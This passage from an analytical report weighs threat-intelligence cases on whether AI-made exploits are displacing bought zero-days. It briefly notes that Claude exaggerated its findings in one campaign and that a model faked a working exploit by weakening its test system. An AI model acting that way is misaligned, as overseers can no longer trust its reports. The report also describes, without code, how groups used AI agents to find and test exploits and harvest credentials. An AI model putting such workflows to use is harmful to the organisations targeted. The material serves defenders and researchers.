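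The group aimed one workflow at *network appliances*, devices such as firewalls that sit between an organisation's network and the internet. AI agents converted an appliance's machine code into a form they could study and suggested where it might contain a flaw. They compared these suggestions with notes on earlier vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and tested them on a copy of the product in the group's lab. If an exploit failed, the agents revised it and tried again. Successful exploits went into the group's private collection.

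Anthropic reports three kinds of result, and they are not equally strong:

- **Possible findings.** One workflow produced "more than a dozen possible zero day findings" on network appliances in a single month. Anthropic does not say how many turned out to be real.
- **Flaws confirmed in the lab.** Research on a major security product, of a kind that detects intrusions, found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, which the group confirmed on its own equipment. In the same project, the group also built exploits that worked against several product lines of security and network appliances.
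- **Attempts on real targets.** The group tried to exploit those same appliances at government organisations in several countries. Anthropic does not report that any attempt succeeded.

The second result is the most important for the exploit market. A lab test is better evidence than a model's own assessment, particularly since Claude had exaggerated its findings in the GTG-1002 campaign. But a test can still mislead, because in the PHP episode a model made an exploit "work" by weakening the system it was testing. Anthropic does not name the products or report that their manufacturers confirmed the flaws. Still, even a few real vulnerabilities in widely used security products would be something governments otherwise buy, and the group found them without Anthropic's strongest models.

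GTG-10007 broke into an education-technology company and copied students' personal data. It also reached a retailer's live systems. Anthropic does not link these intrusions to the newly found flaws, and says the group got into some networks with weak or stolen passwords. Anthropic also says the group stole citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency, but that the operators' hands-on work targeted only victims inside China. Both statements can be true only if an automated workflow collected the records.

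### A WordPress flaw with real victims

GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist who worked on stolen keys, used less ambitious methods but had clearer success. The actor got into European political organisations mainly through an undocumented flaw in how WordPress handles reinstallation. The flaw was a *race condition*, which means it depended on timing. If the attacker acted at the right moment, the site created a new administrator account for them without requiring a password.

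In one session, the actor used Claude to write and debug the exploit and build a setup for testing it. The exploit worked on at least four websites. The actor broke into at least 14 of 42 targets in the whole campaign, so most of the known break-ins may have relied on other methods, such as using a search page that exposed a political platform's data.

Anthropic does not say whether Claude or the hacktivist found the flaw, so the case shows only that AI helped one person turn an unreported vulnerability into a working attack. Unlike the exploit Google caught in May, this one had confirmed victims.

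### The cases compared

In these cases, the evidence that an exploit worked on real victims is strongest where AI's role in finding the flaw is smallest or least certain. This may be partly because Google and Anthropic intervened before some of the exploits could do harm. Victims are also less likely to notice an attack through an unreported flaw, so some successful attacks may have gone unrecorded.

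| Case | Type of flaw | Who found it | Evidence of AI's role | Worked on real victims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exploit_agent | Patched flaws in web applications | Other people; AI worked the flaws out again from patches | The system itself, on an exposed server | Yes, according to Google |
| PaperCut campaign | Two public flaws in print software | Unknown; attackers were using them before disclosure | GreyNoise's investigation | Yes, 440 installations |
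| APT45 | Publicly catalogued flaws | Other people | Thousands of prompts that Google observed | None reported |
| May 2026 zero-day | Logic flaw; attacker also needs a password | Attackers with AI support, Google believes | Style of the script | None known |
| GTG-10007 | Unknown flaws in security products and possibly network appliances | Claude, under the group's direction | Activity that Anthropic observed on Claude | Attempts, but no reported success |
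| GTG-50029 | Undocumented timing flaw in WordPress | Not stated | Claude session in which the actor built the exploit | Yes, at least four websites |

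## Whether attackers are still buying exploits

If AI-made exploits were replacing bought ones, the effects should be clearest where exploits cost the most. Investigators would begin to find AI-made exploits for phones and browsers. Governments that could make their own would need commercial surveillance vendors less, so the vendors' share of known zero-days would shrink. Sellers who lost customers would have to lower their prices.

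Published reports so far support none of these predictions, though they contain too little about prices to test the last one. The most informative case is a Russian group that used AI at every stage of its operations and also had an iPhone exploit chain that others seem to have built.

### Who used zero-days in 2025

Google's review of 2025 is a useful baseline because it mostly predates the known cases of attackers using AI to exploit unreported flaws. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days. Of these, 43 were in enterprise products, the most in any year, including 21 in security and networking products. Browsers accounted for less than 10 percent of the total, a historic low. Most of the other figures were higher than in 2024 but close to those for 2023.

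| Zero-days exploited | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| In phone operating systems | 17 | 9 | 15 |
| Attributed to China-linked spies | 12 | 5 | at least 10 |
| Attributed to financially motivated groups | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Charrier and colleagues credit the fall in browser zero-days to better browser security, but add that attackers have also become harder to observe. The rise in phone zero-days overstates the increase in attacks, because one attack could add several zero-days to the count. Several of the chains discovered in 2025 used three or more vulnerabilities, and researchers recovered more complete chains than before.

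Figures for surveillance vendors suggest that AI has not displaced the buying of exploits. In 2025, Google attributed more zero-days to these vendors and their customers than to traditional state-sponsored spies, for the first time since it began tracking zero-days. The vendors' customers paid for their exploits, so buying was clearly still common that year. But AI models were much weaker at finding and exploiting flaws for most of 2025, so the figure is only a baseline for measuring displacement. Testing for displacement would require the same attribution for 2026, and Google published its 2025 figures only in March 2026.

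AI-made exploits might first compete with bought ones in network appliances, the main target of China-linked spies. Charrier and colleagues found that many flaws in enterprise products come from basic mistakes, such as failing to check input, and that attackers can exploit them reliably without corrupting memory. GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group with the "exploit foundry", chose the same kind of target.

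Even there, an AI-made exploit would not necessarily replace a purchase. Charrier and colleagues think that Chinese espionage groups are getting better at developing exploits and sharing them with one another. They also describe a campaign that may have stolen source code from technology companies, which could help the attackers find new flaws. For groups like these, AI may be replacing the work of colleagues rather than exploits bought from brokers.

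### Ransomware groups and private exploits

VulnCheck (2026) found in its annual exploit report that 56.4 percent of the vulnerabilities linked to ransomware in 2025 were discovered through zero-day exploitation. CSO Online's *Zero-day exploits hit enterprises faster and harder* (2026) gives the total number of ransomware-linked vulnerabilities as 39, so 56.4 percent is 22 of them.

Google's count is much lower. Google attributed nine zero-days to financially motivated groups, and only two of those were used in operations that reportedly led to ransomware. The two companies are probably counting different things. VulnCheck's percentage may include flaws that spies used first and ransomware gangs took up once they were public.

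VulnCheck also found that a third of the ransomware flaws still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. CSO Online takes this as a sign that the gangs develop their own exploits and keep them private. They may, but they could also be buying exploits privately. "Commercial" here probably refers to exploits in products for security testers, so VulnCheck's data wouldn't show private purchases.

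In one case from Google's review, the exploit may have come from an outside supplier. In July 2025 UNC2165, a criminal group that overlaps with the Russian gang Evil Corp, used a zero-day in the file-compression program WinRAR. Google had never before seen the group break in with a zero-day. Other attackers, possibly including a separate Russian group, RomCom, were exploiting the same flaw in the same period. The attackers may have bought the exploit from the same seller, but they could also have shared it or copied it from one another.

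### The rise in 2026

Otto reports that Google counted an average of eight zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in the earlier part of 2026. It counted 22 in August alone, 2.75 times the 2025 average.

This ratio cannot show whether attackers made or bought the extra exploits. Suppose they bought six of the eight exploits in an average month of 2025 and made two. The 22 in August could then be six bought and 16 made, perhaps with AI, or 20 bought and two made. Better detection would also raise the count, even if attackers had changed nothing. Defenders now use AI to look for flaws too, and each flaw they report gives investigators something new to search for in old records.

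August is also only one month, and zero-days tend to come in groups. The two PaperCut flaws, for example, were both under attack in late August. The comparison with earlier months is also uncertain, because the 2026 average may include August. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026), which covers January to August, gives Google's average for 2026 as 11 a month. If that includes all 22 from August, the other seven months averaged only about nine, hardly more than in 2025.

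That study, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), is more informative than the August figure because it also covers n-days. Markovic reports that Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. If these totals are made up of zero-days and n-days, the monthly averages imply the following:

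- **2025:** 8 × 12 = 96 zero-days, which leaves 31 n-days, or fewer than three a month.
- **January to August 2026:** 11 × 8 = 88 zero-days, which leaves 53 n-days, or between six and seven a month.

N-days more than doubled while zero-days rose by a little over a third, though these increases are approximate because the averages are rounded. This fits the conclusion of Google's researchers, whom Greig (2026) quotes in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* as saying that the increase came from attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws, not from "a flood of new zero-days". The number of exploited flaws that Google rates as high risk rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026.

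The growth in n-days also fits Google's suggestion that attackers may find AI more useful for n-days than for zero-days. Google can't be sure without knowing how attackers made each exploit. If the suggestion is right, AI is mostly adding exploits that buyers of zero-days don't want.

Attackers also exploit flaws that other people find with AI. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and BeyondTrust disclosed it in February 2026. Google saw one group exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more within a week.

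Such flaws are becoming more plentiful, with monthly disclosures doubling from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. But Google had seen attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. Attackers were already ignoring nearly all the available flaws, so a larger supply does little by itself to reduce demand for the few exploits that work on a well-defended, fully updated device.

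### A Russian group's iPhone exploits

GTG-20006, the Russian espionage actor that had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it, automated much of its work but still used other people's exploits. Anthropic found that the group used AI to research targets, register domains, send phishing emails and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. It gained access mainly by tricking people into approving it through a cloud service's genuine sign-in process, which requires no exploit.

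The group had DarkSword, an exploit chain for iPhones. Anthropic doesn't say how the group got it or whether it ever worked on a victim.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) traces the chain back to November 2025. DarkSword uses six vulnerabilities to take full control of an iPhone that opens a malicious web page, and three of them were zero-days when attackers used them. Google identified these users:

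- **UNC6748**, a group it does not link to any country, targeted people in Saudi Arabia through a fake Snapchat site.
- **PARS Defense**, a Turkish surveillance vendor, was linked to attacks in Turkey and, through a different customer, in Malaysia.
- **UNC6353**, a suspected Russian espionage group, planted the chain on Ukrainian websites from December 2025 or earlier.

Google does not name the developers, but it believes all these users adapted the same original code. A Russian comment in UNC6353's version suggests the group didn't know whether the exploit still needed one of the settings.

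Researchers disagree about who built DarkSword. Lookout, a mobile security company that worked with Google on the case, argues in *Attackers Wielding DarkSword Threaten iOS Users* (2026) that UNC6353's exploit chains were probably developed for leading surveillance vendors and reached the group through a second-hand market. It suggests that the group may have connections to brokers such as Operation Zero, a Russian company, but offers no record of a sale. In CyberScoop's *Second iOS exploit kit now in use by suspected Russian hackers*, Rocky Cole of the security company iVerify also said that a commercial spyware vendor might have made DarkSword. Schneier on Security's *DarkSword Malware* (2026) calls it "probably government designed".

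GTG-20006 may not have paid for the exploit chain. Schneier on Security reports that a version leaked online a week after researchers identified the chain. If that means a week after Google's announcement in March 2026, anyone could have downloaded it for much of the period Anthropic covers. Another Russian group could also have passed it on. Neither Anthropic nor Google reports that GTG-20006 and UNC6353 are the same group.

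It is much clearer that GTG-20006 did not create DarkSword with its own AI agents. Several unrelated attackers were using the exploit chain, and Lookout found references in its code to iOS versions from spring 2024, probably left over from an earlier version. This is only one case, and the group was not using the strongest models. But a capable group with plenty of AI still relied on someone else's phone exploits, and phones are where replacing bought exploits with AI-built ones would matter most.

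AI may have made DarkSword more useful to buyers. Lookout found signs of AI-written code in the page that received stolen data, including a folder emoji in its heading, and in some of the code that ran on victims' phones. Lookout thinks UNC6353 had little experience with phone exploits and may have used AI to add features to a kit it had bought, although an earlier owner could have added them. If Lookout is right, AI lets less skilled groups use exploits they could not have adapted before, which would increase demand for second-hand exploits. The evidence is thin because it rests on the style of the code, as it did for the zero-day that Google reported in May 2026. It also concerns the software around the exploits, not the exploits themselves.

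### Attackers who log in

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates rarely needed anything like DarkSword, because Anthropic found that most of their intrusions began with stolen credentials. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. A second automated system collected access tokens for GitHub, where many companies store their source code. Most of that affiliate's confirmed break-ins used credentials from these two systems.

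AI helped the affiliates do more with each credential. In one intrusion, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

The affiliates did exploit some flaws. One broke into a software provider through a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser through a trusted website. The same affiliate also claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies it had broken into and extorted. If so, it was selling information about vulnerabilities.

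None of this is good evidence of displacement. Criminals of this kind were stealing passwords long before they had AI, and Anthropic doesn't suggest that they would otherwise have bought zero-days. Stolen credentials haven't made exploits unimportant, either. Charrier and colleagues report that exploiting vulnerabilities was still the most common way in among the break-ins Mandiant investigated, ahead of stolen credentials and phishing.

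### Prices

A fall in exploit prices would be the most direct sign that buyers had found an alternative, but neither Google's zero-day figures nor the research on DarkSword includes prices. They therefore do not show whether brokers offered less for phone and browser exploits in 2025 and 2026. Lookout says only that kits like DarkSword are "thought to be extremely expensive".

Brokers' advertised offers would be imperfect evidence in any case. A broker can announce a very large sum to attract researchers, then pay it only for an exploit that meets demanding conditions, or never pay it. The price a government then pays the broker is usually secret.

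Even a real fall in sale prices could have causes other than displacement. An old exploit chain sold second-hand should cost less than a new one, particularly once some of its flaws have been patched. AI could also lower prices by helping defenders find and fix flaws sooner, because buyers will pay less for an exploit that stops working sooner. But sellers might instead charge more, because they would have fewer working exploits. To detect displacement, researchers would need prices for comparable exploits over time and some evidence that buyers had begun making their own.

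### Scarce exploits or scarce labour

One reading of this record is that AI is starting to make working exploits less scarce. GTG-10007's lab results support this reading, because once a group has built a system like that, each further search takes little extra effort. The growth in n-days also supports it. On this reading, phones and browsers are harder to exploit, and AI-made exploits will reach them later.

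Anthropic argues that AI matters more in the rest of the attack. An exploit may give access to a mailbox, but someone still has to choose the target, get past the security software and find the useful messages among thousands. GTG-20006 automated much of that work, and GTG-1002 had done so earlier with mostly open-source tools. If Anthropic is right, the exploit market could even grow. An intelligence service that can search every phone it breaks into, not just the few its analysts have time for, gets more from each exploit and has reason to pay more for it.

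If a government agency had stopped buying exploits and started making them with models on its own computers, Anthropic's selected cases would not include it. But so far Anthropic's interpretation fits the known cases better, for both phones and crime that starts with stolen passwords. Network appliances are the most likely exception, because spies already want exploits for them and many of their flaws are simple.
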